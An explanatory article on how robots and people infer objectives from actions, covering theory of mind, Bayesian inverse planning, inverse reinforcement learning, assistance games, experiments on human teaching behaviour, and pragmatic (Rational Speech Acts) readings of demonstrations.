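# How robots can read human actions as teaching: theory of mind and the inference of objectives

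## Inferring what a person wants from what they do

A robot that helps a person needs to know what she wants. Sometimes she can tell it, but often she cannot list everything she cares about, or she gets the list wrong, and the robot has to work out her aim from what she does. Psychologists have long studied how people infer each other's aims, and since about 2000 AI researchers have built programs that do something similar with a formal model of choice. A person who knows that the robot is watching may also choose her actions partly to inform it. If the robot overlooks this, or assumes she is doing it when she isn't, it can misjudge what she wants.

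Researchers call what she wants her *objective* and write it as θ (theta). An objective can be a plain goal, such as "make tea", or a reward function, which is a rule that assigns a number to each situation and action according to how much she would like it. The robot does not know θ at the start.

### Theory of mind

Premack and Woodruff (1978) named the human version of this skill *theory of mind*, by which they meant attributing mental states, such as purposes and beliefs, to oneself and others. They called it a theory because nobody can see a mental state directly, and because attributing one lets an observer predict behaviour. They showed a chimpanzee named Sarah videos of a man struggling to reach some bananas, then offered her pairs of photographs, with one in each pair showing the solution. She chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials. She may have understood what the man was after, or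 she may only have completed a familiar sequence of events, and Premack and Woodruff conceded that this experiment alone could not show which. Studies of human subjects raise the same doubt about whether an observer is reasoning about a mind or following a simple cue.

Psychologists usually test for theory of mind with false beliefs. A child watches a character put an object in one place and leave. Someone then moves the object, and the child says where the character will look for it. Children begin to answer correctly at around four, according to *Why Do Children From Age 4 Fail True Belief Tasks?* (Schidelko and Rakoczy, 2025). Researchers still dispute what a correct answer proves, because many children of that age start to fail an easier version in which the character saw the move. The paper's experiment with 165 children suggests that confusing test questions cause these failures.

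Roboticists took up the idea in the early 2000s. Jung (2026), in *Beyond Theory of Mind in Robotics*, calls it the field's dominant paradigm for social interaction and wants roboticists to move past it.

### Planning in reverse

How might an observer get from behaviour to a goal? Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed that people run a planner backwards. Ordinary planning starts with a goal and asks what to do. An observer doing inverse planning takes each goal the person might have, works out what a fairly sensible person with that goal would do in this situation, and then favours the goals that make the actual behaviour likely. The arithmetic is Bayes' rule:

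P(θ | actions, situation) ∝ P(actions | θ, situation) × P(θ | situation)

The last term is the *prior*, the probability the observer gives to an objective before seeing any actions. The middle term is the *likelihood*, the probability of these actions if θ were the objective. Multiplying the two for every candidate objective, then scaling the results so that they add up to one, gives the *posterior*, the probability of each objective after the observer has seen the actions. (The sign ∝ means "is proportional to".) If the observer leaves an objective off the list of candidates, its prior is zero, and its posterior stays zero whatever the person does.

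The likelihood calls for a model of how people choose. Perfect choice will not do, because then a single slip would rule out the true goal for good. The usual remedy is to assume that the person is *Boltzmann-rational*, meaning that she takes better actions more often, with a probability that rises exponentially with their value:

P(a | s, θ) ∝ exp(β Q(s, a; θ))

Here s is the current state of the world, a is an action, and Q is the total reward she can expect, under objective θ, from taking that action now and continuing from there. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) calls β the *rationality coefficient* and traces the formula to the Luce choice rule, a standard model of decision making in psychology and econometrics. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, regardless of its value. As β grows without limit, she always takes the best one. In between,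 an action that is better by one unit of value is e^β times as likely as its rival, so β can be interpreted only once the units of Q are fixed. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) divides Q by a number λ instead of multiplying it by β, so a larger λ means more random choices.

A person in a kitchen wants either tea or soup, and a robot sees her reach for the kettle instead of opening the cupboard. If she wants tea, reaching for the kettle is worth 2 and opening the cupboard is worth 1. If she wants soup, the values are reversed.

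With β = 1, a tea-maker does this with probability e² / (e² + e¹) = 0.73, and a soup-maker with probability e¹ / (e¹ + e²) = 0.27. If the robot starts out thinking tea and soup equally likely, its posterior probability for tea is (0.5 × 0.73) / (0.5 × 0.73 + 0.5 × 0.27) = 0.73. The table repeats this calculation for other values of β, and for a robot that started out thinking tea unlikely.

| β | P(kettle, if tea) | P(kettle, if soup) | Posterior for tea, prior 0.5 | Posterior for tea, prior 0.1 |
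|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.94 |

The reach is identical in every row; only the assumed reliability of the person changes. At β = 5, one reach moves a robot from 90 per cent sure of soup to 94 per cent sure of tea. At β = 1, evidence builds up slowly. A second choice of the same kind would take the even-prior robot from 0.73 to 0.88, while a second choice that favoured soup by the same margin would instead return it to 0.5. Choosing β is therefore a serious modelling decision, and a fragile one, because people also stray from the formula in systematic ways that no single number can capture.

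### Do people reason like this?

Baker and colleagues tested the idea on 16 people, who watched a dot, described to them as an alien, move through a simple maze containing three marked goals, A, B and C. The animation paused along the way, and the participants rated how likely each goal was. Some of the mazes had a wall with a gap in it, which gave a dot heading for B a short cut. When the dot went round the wall instead, participants rated B less likely, even though the dot had not moved away from B. They were comparing its path with the one it would have taken if B were its goal.

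The version of inverse planning in which a goal can occasionally change matched people's ratings with a correlation of 0.97, compared with 0.82 for a version with one fixed goal. But a crude rule, that the goal is probably whatever the dot has just moved towards, reached 0.96. This is the same problem as with Sarah, because in most of these mazes a simple cue gives the same answer as a theory of mind. The two accounts differed in a small group of trials with the gap, where the latest steps pointed equally to A and B. The crude rule rated the two goals about equally likely, but people rated A nearly twice as likely as B because they remembered the detour. The evidence for inverse planning in this experiment comes largely from those trials, though a follow-up, in which people judged after the fact what the dot had been aiming for earlier, separated the two accounts a little further (0.95 against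 0.91).

The fixed-goal model fit best at β = 0.5 and the changing-goal model at β = 2. The fixed-goal model did not allow for a change of mind, so it could only treat a detour as noise. A low β can therefore mean that a person is erratic or that the observer is considering too few explanations.

These models assume that the agent sees the whole maze, but real people act on beliefs that are sometimes false. In *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011) describe Harold, who walks to the campus library on a Sunday and finds it locked. Presumably he wanted a book and thought the library was open. But he might have needed the book so badly that he went even though he thought the library was probably closed, or he might have known it was closed and come to use the returns box. Different combinations of beliefs and desires can explain the same action, so the observer has to infer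 them together.

They solve this by running the same reverse calculation over pairs, each made up of a set of desires and a set of starting beliefs. The imagined agent updates its beliefs based on what it can see. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, tested a fuller version with a scenario in which a student leaves his office and sees a Korean food truck. He walks past it and round a building, finds a Lebanese truck there, and turns back to the Korean one. Observers conclude that he wanted Mexican food most and expected to find a Mexican truck behind the building, even though no Mexican truck appears in the scene.

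Over 73 such scenarios, the model's estimates correlated with people's judgements at 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. In a version of the model where the student always knew where every truck was, the correlations fell to 0.72 for desires and roughly zero for beliefs. Letting the student walk without effort had a similar effect, since an observer can learn from a detour only if walking takes effort. A set of motion cues, with weights fitted to the data, did as well as the full model on beliefs (0.77) but much worse on desires (0.62). In a second experiment, people had to infer from a student's search where the food carts stood. The motion cues correlated with their judgements at 0.61, compared with 0.91 for the full model.

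A person's beliefs are harder to infer than their goals. As Baker and colleagues remark, we can see a hand move towards a glass, but no movement shows what the person thinks is in it. This will matter for robots, because those beliefs may be about the robot itself.

This is good evidence that people's judgements are close to those of a Bayesian running a planner in reverse, at least in small worlds where someone has listed the possible goals in advance. It does not establish that the brain does the calculation this way, and Baker and colleagues are careful not to claim that it does.

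### Inverse reinforcement learning

The engineering counterpart is older than the maze experiments. In reinforcement learning, a program starts with a reward function and learns how to collect as much reward as it can. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) addresses the reverse problem, *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL), which is to recover the reward function from behaviour that is already optimal. One attraction of IRL is apprenticeship, in which a program learns from an expert's behaviour. An expert may drive well and still be unable to write down a formula for good driving.

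Behaviour never uniquely determines the reward. Choi and Kim (2011), in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that there are typically infinitely many reward functions under which the same behaviour is optimal. For example, doubling every reward does not change which behaviour is optimal, and a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal, including the expert's.

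Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with this by combining prior knowledge with the expert's actions to get a probability distribution over reward functions instead of a single answer. The calculation is the same as in the kitchen example, but with many more candidates. As Ho and colleagues set it out, the observer multiplies together the Boltzmann probabilities of each step in a demonstration for every candidate reward function, weights the results by the prior and rescales them.

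### The assistance game

In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) point out that a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning should use the reward function it infers to help her get coffee, not to get coffee for itself. They also identify a less obvious flaw in plain inverse reinforcement learning, which is that making coffee efficiently in front of a robot is a poor way to teach it about coffee. A good teacher would show it where the spare beans are and what to do if someone leaves the pot on the heat, neither of which is part of making one cup quickly.

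They therefore described the situation as a game for two players, which they named cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) and which other researchers also call an *assistance game*. Human and robot share one reward, and only the human knows what it is. In symbols the game is

M = ⟨S, {A_H, A_R}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩

with these parts:

- S is the set of states the world can be in.
- A_H and A_R are the actions open to the human and to the robot.
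- T gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and both players' actions.
- Θ is the set of possible objectives, and R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) is the reward for a state and a pair of actions when the objective is θ.
- P₀ is the probability of each starting state and objective. Both players know it.
- γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

The game begins with a starting state and a value of θ drawn at random from P₀. Only the human sees θ. At every step, the human and the robot both see the state, act, see each other's action, and receive the same reward.

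This definition gives the human a reason to teach, even though it doesn't mention teaching. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1 and the robot starts with no information about its value. The human goes first and can make two items in any mix. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

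Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she considers only her own turn, she makes two staples and earns 1.02. A robot that assumes she is doing this infers that θ is below one half. It acts on the average of that range, 0.25, and makes 90 staples, which are worth 45.9 to her. If she instead makes one of each, she earns 1.00. The robot reasons that only someone who values the two equally would make a mixture, so it makes 50 of each, which are worth 50 to her. She loses 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

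The robot in this example concludes that her θ is 0.5 when it is actually 0.49, and she is better off for this small error. She informs the robot in order to get useful help, so she has no reason to inform it when its next move does not depend on what it learns. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found the same kind of teaching in the solutions to larger assistance games.

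To teach a robot well, a person has to keep track of what it believes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that every assistance game has a best pair of strategies that depend only on the state of the world and the robot's current belief about her objective, θ. So both need a theory of mind, the robot to reason about her objective and the person to reason about its beliefs. These strategies are the best the two could do if they coordinated perfectly in advance, which a real person and a real robot will seldom do.

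### The premise of standard IRL

Standard inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) doesn't account for people teaching through their actions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call its premise "demonstration by expert", meaning that the human acts as she would if there were no robot. Fisac and colleagues describe it as the assumption that she acts as though the robot already knew her objective. In both versions, she has nothing to gain by being informative, and the robot treats every action as a step in the task.

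The premise of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is that a person would act the same way if the robot were switched off, for example when reaching for a kettle. This is a fair description of much human behaviour, because most people, most of the time, are just getting on with things. It is least plausible when someone is deliberately demonstrating a task to a robot, which is the main use engineers had in mind for IRL. Experiments with human demonstrators support this doubt.

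## How people act differently when they are teaching

A cyclist pedals to get somewhere. If she takes her hands off the handlebars while a friend rides beside her, she gets there no sooner, but her friend sees that she can balance without them. *Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020) uses cases like these to distinguish two kinds of action. People take an *instrumental* action, such as pedalling, to change something in the world. They take a *belief-directed* action, such as letting go of the handlebars, to change what an observer believes.

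Many actions are meant both to get something done and to teach. A father who ties his daughter's shoes in front of her wants the shoes tied, but he also wants her to learn how. He probably goes more slowly than usual, exaggerates some movements and repeats the important part. Demonstrations for a robot usually have both purposes too, because the person does the task while showing it.

Other behaviour can look like teaching. Clumsy people also take detours and repeat themselves, but their detours are scattered rather than placed where an observer would learn most from them. Efficient people can be informative by accident. Someone who walks straight to the fridge shows that she wants something from it, but she would take the same route if nobody were watching. When the quickest route is also the clearest, an observer cannot tell from her behaviour alone whether she is teaching.

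Pointing at the fridge is meant to change what an observer believes, but it isn't a demonstration. Pointing works because both people know what a pointing finger means, while an observer can work out what a demonstration means from the action's ordinary purpose. The observer still has to recognise that the demonstration is meant for them. *Communicative intent modulates production and comprehension of actions and gestures* (Trujillo, Simanova and colleagues, 2018) points out that a direct look from the demonstrator helps.

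### Showing and doing

In their 2016 paper, *Showing versus Doing*, Ho and colleagues turned the idea into a model that predicts what a teacher will do. She imagines an observer who infers her objective by planning in reverse, and who thinks she is simply doing the task. She then favours the paths that would lead this observer to the right answer:

P(path | θ) ∝ P_observer(θ | path)^α

The right-hand side is the observer's posterior probability for the teacher's true objective, raised to the power α. At α = 0 she is equally likely to pick any path, and as α grows she increasingly favors the path that makes her objective clearest.

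Suppose a teacher's goal lies up and to the right, and another possible goal lies directly to the right. Someone who just wants to reach the first goal is equally likely to start by going up or right. Someone who wants to reach the second starts by going right nine times in ten. An observer who thinks the two goals equally likely gives the first a probability of 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1) = 0.83 after a step up, but only 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.9) = 0.36 after a step right. If we treat this first step as the whole path, a teacher with α = 1 goes up with probability 0.83 / (0.83 + 0.36) = 0.70, and a teacher with α = 5 does so with probability 0.99.

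The formula does not include the teacher's own reward for a path, although Ho and colleagues leave out very long paths and ones that a person just doing the task would almost never take. A teacher who follows it may go back and forth over the same squares if that makes her goal clearer. In the 2020 version of the model, she weighs her own reward against what the observer learns.

Ho and colleagues tested the 2016 model on 60 people recruited online, who moved around a grid with three possible goals. They told one group where the reward was and paid them for reaching it. They told the other group to show a partner where it was, and paid them according to how well the partner did. For two of the goals, one route was clearer than the other. People in the showing group took the clearer route on an average of 1.82 trials out of 3, compared with 1.05 in the doing group. (The paper scores each goal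 out of three, although the trial order it prints has only two trials for one of them. Both groups had the same trials, so the comparison stands.)

The showing group did not really need to take clearer routes, because anyone watching would see where they ended up. On the way to the third goal, they also swerved more often than the doing group, on 0.83 trials against 0.26, which the model did not predict. Ho and colleagues suggest that the showing group may have been trying to make it obvious that they were now heading straight for the goal. They still took the less clear route to the other goals about four times in ten, so an instruction to teach makes informative actions more likely but does not guarantee them.

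In a second experiment, with 58 people after exclusions, the showing group had something harder to convey. The grid had orange, purple and cyan tiles. Each colour was either safe or lost the player two points when stepped on, which made eight possible reward functions, and reaching the goal earned ten points. After everyone had practised, the researchers told them which colours were safe. They also told the showing group that a partner would watch their moves and then play on a different grid. Copying the route would not help on the new grid, so the partner had to learn which colours were safe.

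People in the doing group took efficient routes. The showing group walked over several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when they could have used white ones (which were always safe), and looped between tiles of different colours. They returned to tiles they had already visited an average of 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 in the doing group. The two groups won about the same number of points, but this is weak evidence about people's willingness to make sacrifices for a pupil, because players lost no points for extra steps on safe tiles.

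Ho and colleagues also gave both groups' paths to a standard IRL algorithm, which recovered the true rewards more accurately from the showing group's paths. So a robot can benefit from teaching even if its model of people doesn't account for teaching, and anyone who wants to add this to the model has to show that it helps further.

### Were they really teaching?

In the 2016 paper, the teaching model fits the showing group better than the model of ordinary planning does, even when the planning model can be as random as needed to fit the data. This suggests that the showing group was not just behaving more randomly. Ho and colleagues run a stricter test in *Communication in Action*. Their first experiment has the same design and number of people as the coloured-tile study, and they describe the 2016 paper as a preliminary version of the work, so this is better treated as a closer analysis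 of the earlier evidence than as a replication.

Two models were fitted to each person's moves. One was purely instrumental, and the other had three extra parameters that let the planner take account of an observer's beliefs. Extra parameters always improve the fit a little. If these three were useless, the statistic that measures the improvement would average about 3 per person. It averaged 3.5 in the doing group and 13.5 in the showing group. The purely instrumental model therefore described the doing group adequately (p = 0.15) and the showing group very poorly (p < 10⁻³⁹).

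In the next experiment, teaching meant losing points. Eighty new participants played on a grid with green "jumper" tiles, which could throw the player forward two squares instead of one. Strong jumpers did this three times out of four and weak ones did it one time in four, and the strength varied between rounds. Players lost one point for each step and ten for landing on a red tile, and they earned fifty for reaching the goal. Everyone knew whether the jumpers were strong or weak. People in the showing group would also win or lose fifty points depending on whether a partner could work out which they were.

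A player can teach her partner by jumping many times and letting him count what happens. A cleverer way is to try to jump over a red tile. Even if the jump fails, he can infer that she expected it to work, because otherwise she would not have risked ten points. This is only worth doing if he thinks about what she is trying to achieve.

Ho and colleagues simulated two teachers, one who assumed a partner with theory of mind and one who assumed a partner who only counts outcomes. Both jumped more often than a player with no one to teach, but only the first took more risky jumps. The real participants in the showing group did both. They made about 0.7 more jumps per round than the doing group, and the odds that a given jump was risky were about 2.7 times as high. They therefore seem to have relied on their partner's theory of mind. The jumps are better evidence of this than the coloured tiles,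 because a person who only wanted to display more of the game had no reason to choose the risky jumps.

This time, the purely instrumental model failed for both groups. The improvement from the three extra numbers was about 4.5 per person for the doing group and 32.4 for the showing group. In the doing group, the extra numbers may reflect habits unrelated to having an audience. Whatever the reason, the assumption that people act only for the task is an approximation even when nobody has asked them to teach.

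### What observers gain

Other people then watched the recorded demonstrations. For the coloured tiles, their odds of judging a colour correctly were about 1.5 times as high when the demonstrator had been teaching. For someone who would otherwise be right 80 per cent of the time, this would raise the odds from 4 to 1 to 6 to 1, or about 86 per cent.

The researchers also told some observers that the demonstrator was trying to communicate. This raised their odds of being right by a factor of only 1.14, which would take an observer from 80 to 82 per cent accuracy, but it raised their confidence by about as much as the better demonstrations did. Believing that they are being taught can apparently make observers much more confident without making them much more accurate. This is a concern for anyone planning to build a robot that assumes it is being taught.

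With the jumper tiles, 320 new observers had odds of a correct answer about 2.3 times as high after watching people who were showing. Telling observers about the demonstrator's intention made no difference. Ho and colleagues suggest that interpretation could add little because observers had only two possibilities to choose between, compared with eight for the coloured tiles. In both experiments, most of the benefit came from the demonstrator's behaviour.

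Interpretation seems to matter more in some studies of children. These studies relate to *natural pedagogy*, a theory by the psychologists Gergely Csibra and György Gergely. According to the theory, when an adult addresses a demonstration to a child, the child takes it as a lesson about how things work in general, not only about the objects in front of her.

In a study by Butler and Markman, which Ho and colleagues discuss, four-year-olds saw an experimenter put a magnetic block down on some paper clips, which stuck to it. He first said "Look, watch this" to some of the children. For others, he placed the block deliberately but without engaging them, or seemed to drop it by accident. All the children then played with similar blocks that were not magnetic. Those he had addressed explored the blocks for longer and tried more often to pick up clips with them than children in the other two groups,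 who behaved much the same as each other. Three-year-olds did not show this pattern.

Király, Csibra and Gergely had infants watch an adult switch on a light by touching it with her head. When the adult had called the infant's name and made eye contact, infants copied the head movement more often if her hands had been free than if she had been holding a blanket. An adult who uses her head when her hands are free must have a reason. Without the greeting, there was no detectable difference in copying between the hands-free and blanket conditions.

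Critics of natural pedagogy have argued that a direct look or the sound of her own name may simply hold a child's attention. Király's team partly guarded against this by having the adult who gave no greeting wait for a colleague to signal that the infant was watching. Ho and colleagues offer a more general explanation than a special instinct for being taught. Adults know many useful things that children don't, so a child who reasons sensibly about why an adult is showing her something will often conclude that it is useful in other situations too. Their model reproduces the broad pattern of these results, but they built it after the results were known, and fitting known results is easier than predicting them.

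### Do people teach robots this way?

In the grid experiments, the demonstrators believed they were teaching another person. They might put less effort into teaching a machine, or have different ideas about what it needs.

Few studies directly compare how people teach robots with how they teach other people. *Robots and Children that Learn Together* (2025) describes a 2022 study in which children used a structured tutoring system to teach either a robot or a younger child, and reports that their teaching behaviour was similar in both cases. This is encouraging, though structured tutoring is fairly different from showing a robot which outcomes one prefers.

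Other studies show that people try to communicate with robots, often in ways the software cannot use. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, asked 18 people to train Sophie, a simulated robot learning by trial and error to bake a cake. They could only use a mouse to send Sophie positive or negative messages, either about the situation in general or about a particular object. The program treated every message as a reward for the state of the kitchen at that moment.

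Fifteen participants sent messages about the empty bowl or tray while it was still on the shelf, when there was nothing yet to reward. They seem to have been telling Sophie, the robot, what to pick up next. About 70 per cent of all rewards were positive, and most people already gave mostly positive rewards in the first quarter of training, when the robot was still performing badly. Some explained afterwards that they thought it would learn better from encouragement. As they got to know the robot, many participants stopped sending messages about objects because these seemed to have no special effect, and people gave more feedback overall once they saw that it was working. All but one succeeded in teaching the task.

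Thomaz and colleagues did not include a group that trained a human pupil, so they could not say how much of this behavior was specific to teaching robots. But the participants clearly wanted to inform Sophie as well as reward it. In a second paper with the same main title, *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) changed the program so that it could accept guidance about what to do next, and its learning improved significantly on several measures.

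People adapt their teaching even to a robot that is learning nothing. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviews 20 studies of people teaching robots. In a few of them, the robot followed a script, but its gaze and responses gave the impression that it was learning, and people exaggerated their actions and adjusted their timing to suit it. In a 2014 study by Vollmer and colleagues, for example, a robot's eye movements were enough to change how people demonstrated. These people were evidently acting on what they thought the robot understood, as belief-directed action requires, even though the robot had no understanding to change.

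The same review describes an experiment by Hou and others in Kim Baraka's group at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam. Their robot learned only after all the demonstrations were over. Between demonstrations, it moved to a new position for some participants and stayed where it was for others. Participants who saw it move put more weight on giving it varied examples. As a result, their data was more varied, and the robot performed better.

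Baraka's group has also asked people how they would like to teach. In *Teaching is a Process* (Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens, 2026), 34 people watched videos of two simulated robots at early, middle and late stages of learning, one cleaning a room and the other pushing a box of medication across a table. After each video, they wrote how they would help. Many of the 204 answers were things one might say to a human pupil, such as advice to slow down. But some people wanted to give the robot a new sensor or a better program, as an engineer would. Others wanted to change the task, for instance by putting fewer vases in the room.

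Nobody in this study taught a robot, and people may not follow their plans when they teach one. Still, the engineers' answers point to a real difference between teaching a child and teaching a robot, whose hardware can be replaced. If a child can't see the blackboard, a teacher may move him closer, but she can't give him better eyes. A person who thinks a robot's failures call for new hardware may stop giving the demonstrations it learns from.

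### Wanting to teach and teaching well

People can try hard to teach a robot and still do it badly. *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration* (Sena and Howard, 2019) reports two experiments, with 30 and 36 people, in which participants had difficulty giving effective demonstrations. Feedback based on a model of the learner made their teaching roughly 169 to 180 per cent more efficient than unguided teaching.

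Teaching a robot is hard partly because it shows little of what it has learned, whereas a human pupil nods, frowns or looks lost. In *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019) had a robot use its gaze to indicate its best guess at the right next action. They found that such feedback can improve both the teaching and the teacher's idea of what the robot can do.

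In *Training Humans to Teach Robots* (Sun, Zhu and Howard, 2026), twenty novices each gave 30 demonstrations of how to pick up a block. The researchers replayed every demonstration on a real robot arm to confirm that it worked. Yet when they trained the arm separately on each person's demonstrations, it succeeded only about 15 per cent of the time. Half of the participants then practised with a headset that displayed a path to follow, a way to grip and a speed limit. The others practised for the same number of demonstrations without this help. Afterwards everyone gave new demonstrations without guidance. Robots trained on the first group's new demonstrations succeeded 75 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for the second group's.

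The first group had learned to be consistent. In a simulated grasping task, Sun and colleagues found that a robot trained on demonstrations with the same path, grip and timing succeeded 87.5 per cent of the time. When only the path varied, success fell to 10 per cent, even though every demonstration still completed the task.

This is nearly the reverse of what worked with the coloured tiles, where good teachers wandered over as many safe colours as they could. An observer of the tiles was trying to infer what the demonstrator valued, and each new safe colour gave him more evidence. The robot arm was learning which movement to make in response to what its camera recorded, not inferring an objective. Seeing 30 different ways of reaching for the same block made the right movement harder to learn. Demonstrations could still be consistent while showing more than one solution. Two months later,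 when the researchers asked the same people to demonstrate routes round both sides of an obstacle, the robot learned to use both, and it still did better with demonstrations from those who had practised with the headset (48.5 per cent success, against 24.5).

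## Literal and pragmatic readings of the same action

If a friend says he ate some of the pizza in the fridge, most people expect to find some left, even though his sentence would still be true if he had eaten all of it. Ho and colleagues use this example to explain how people infer more from words than their literal meaning. The friend wants to inform his listener, and both of them know this. He would have said "all" if he had finished the pizza, and because he didn't, the listener concludes that some is left.

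Linguists call this a *pragmatic* reading, while a *literal* reading uses only what the words mean. An observer can also read a person's actions either way, and the mathematics for doing so comes largely from models of language and teaching.

### What the speaker could have said

The philosopher Paul Grice proposed in 1975 that listeners draw these conclusions by assuming that speakers try to be truthful, informative and brief. In *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, Frank and Goodman (2012) turned this idea into a calculation that became known as the *Rational Speech Acts* model.

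Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, set the model out in layers. At the bottom is an imaginary literal listener, who rules out any situation in which the sentence would be false and otherwise keeps his earlier beliefs. Above him is a speaker who chooses her sentence by asking what this listener would make of it:

P_speaker(u | m) ∝ exp(α [ln P_literal(m | u) − cost(u)])

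Here m is the situation she wants to convey, u is a sentence she could use, and cost(u) is the effort of saying it. The number α sets how reliably she picks the best sentence, as β does for actions. At the top level, a pragmatic listener uses Bayes' rule to infer which situation would have led such a speaker to say what she said.

*The Rational Speech Act Framework* (Degen, 2023) works through a case in which Alex may have eaten any number of four cookies, and a speaker can say that Alex ate none, some or all of them. A literal listener with no prior expectations who hears "some" gives one, two, three and four cookies a probability of 1/4 each. If the speaker knows that Alex ate all four, "all" would lead this listener to give the truth a probability of 1, and "some" a probability of 1/4. With α = 1 and no utterance costs, she chooses in proportion to these probabilities, so she says "all"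 four times in five and "some" one time in five. If Alex ate one, two or three, she has to say "some". A pragmatic listener who hears "some" therefore gives four cookies a probability of 0.2 / (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.2) = 1/16.

In this model, hearing "some" makes "all" less likely but doesn't rule it out, and the listener's conclusion also depends on what he already believed. If he knows that Alex nearly always empties the plate, four cookies may still be his best guess.

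Frank and Goodman tested their version on 745 people recruited online, who placed bets about small sets of objects. In a scene with a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, the word "blue" fits two objects. But a speaker who meant the circle could have said "circle", so the model gives the blue square a probability of 0.6 and the blue circle 0.4. One group bet on which word a speaker would use, and a second bet on which object a speaker meant by a given word. A third group did the same as the second for a word they didn't know, which showed how much each object stood out to begin with.

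The model's predictions correlated with people's bets at 0.98 for speakers and 0.99 for listeners. Some bets were easy because the word fitted only one object or did not fit an object at all. When Frank and Goodman removed the predictions of 0 and 100 per cent, the correlation for listeners was still high, at 0.87. This is a better measure of how well the model captures pragmatic reasoning.

### Choosing examples for a learner

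A teacher who gives examples faces much the same problem as the speaker. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, describe teacher and learner with a pair of equations, in which h is the idea to be taught and d is the set of examples:

P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α

P_learner(h | d) ∝ P_teacher(d | h) × P(h)

The first equation has the same form as the rule for choosing a clear path in *Showing versus Doing*. The second describes how the learner infers which idea would have led a helpful teacher to choose these examples. Each equation depends on the other, so a solution consists of a way of teaching and a way of learning that are consistent with each other.

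In one experiment, a teacher has to convey the position of a rectangle on a board by marking points inside or outside it. The teacher should mark opposite corners if the learner always draws the tightest rectangle around two inside points, and the learner should draw that rectangle if the teacher always marks opposite corners.

Eighteen students acted as teachers. After adjusting for area, 87 per cent of the points they marked inside the rectangle fell in the corners, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random marking. The points they marked outside clustered just as strongly near the rectangle's edge. Other students then saw pairs of points and were told that a teacher had chosen them. They tended to draw rectangles with the inside points near the corners. Students who picked the points themselves and then found out which were inside did not show this tendency. Neither group had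 a real teacher, so the learners were responding to what they believed about where the points came from.

### Actions have no dictionary

The literal listener starts from a dictionary, but there is no dictionary for reaching, walking or stacking blocks. Ho and colleagues use inverse planning instead. An action's basic meaning is the goal it would ordinarily serve, and the observer can then add a pragmatic reading.

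A *literal human* pursues her objective without considering what the robot will infer from her actions. A *literal robot* infers her objective by assuming she is a literal human. A *pedagogic human* chooses actions partly for what the literal robot will infer from them. A *pragmatic robot* infers her objective by assuming she is a pedagogic human.

In models of language, the literal listener is mostly a device for starting the calculation, and Degen notes that researchers do not usually claim that such listeners exist. Literal humans certainly do exist, so a robot that reads actions pragmatically may be watching someone who is not communicating, a problem that listeners seldom have.

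### Grass or pavement

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, write the recursion in two lines, where r is the reward function the human has in mind, d is her demonstration and k is the level of reasoning:

P_robot,k(r | d) ∝ P_human,k(d | r)

P_human,k+1(d | r) ∝ P_robot,k(r | d)

These lines assume that the robot initially treats every r as equally likely. Otherwise, the first line also needs a prior. Level 0 is the literal human and literal robot, and level 1 is the pedagogic human and pragmatic robot (which Milli and Dragan call a pedagogic robot).

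In one example, a robot watches a person walk somewhere. It knows that the pavement is always allowed and has to work out whether the grass is too. If grass is allowed, a literal human is equally likely to take either route. If it is forbidden, she takes the pavement. When the literal robot sees her on the pavement, it gives "forbidden" a probability of 1 / (1 + 1/2) = 2/3. If it saw her on the grass, it would be certain that grass is allowed.

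Now suppose that grass is allowed and she wants the robot to know. Walking on the grass would make the literal robot certain that grass is allowed, while walking on the pavement would make it give that rule a probability of only 1/3. She chooses between the two in proportion to these probabilities, 1 to 1/3, so she takes the pavement one time in four. A pragmatic robot accounts for this, so when it sees her on the pavement, it gives "forbidden" a probability of 1 / (1 + 1/4) = 4/5. The table continues the calculation. Its last column shows how often the robot would be right if it always guessed the more likely rule, assuming that human and robot are at the same level and the two rules are equally common.

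| Level | Human takes pavement, if grass is allowed | Robot's belief in "forbidden" after seeing her on the pavement | Robot guesses right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 4/5 | 7/8 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 6/7 | 11/12 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 8/9 | 15/16 |

At every level, the robot guesses that the grass is forbidden if the human takes the pavement and allowed if the human takes the grass. It is right more often at higher levels only because the human chooses more helpfully. The pragmatic reading changes only the robot's confidence.

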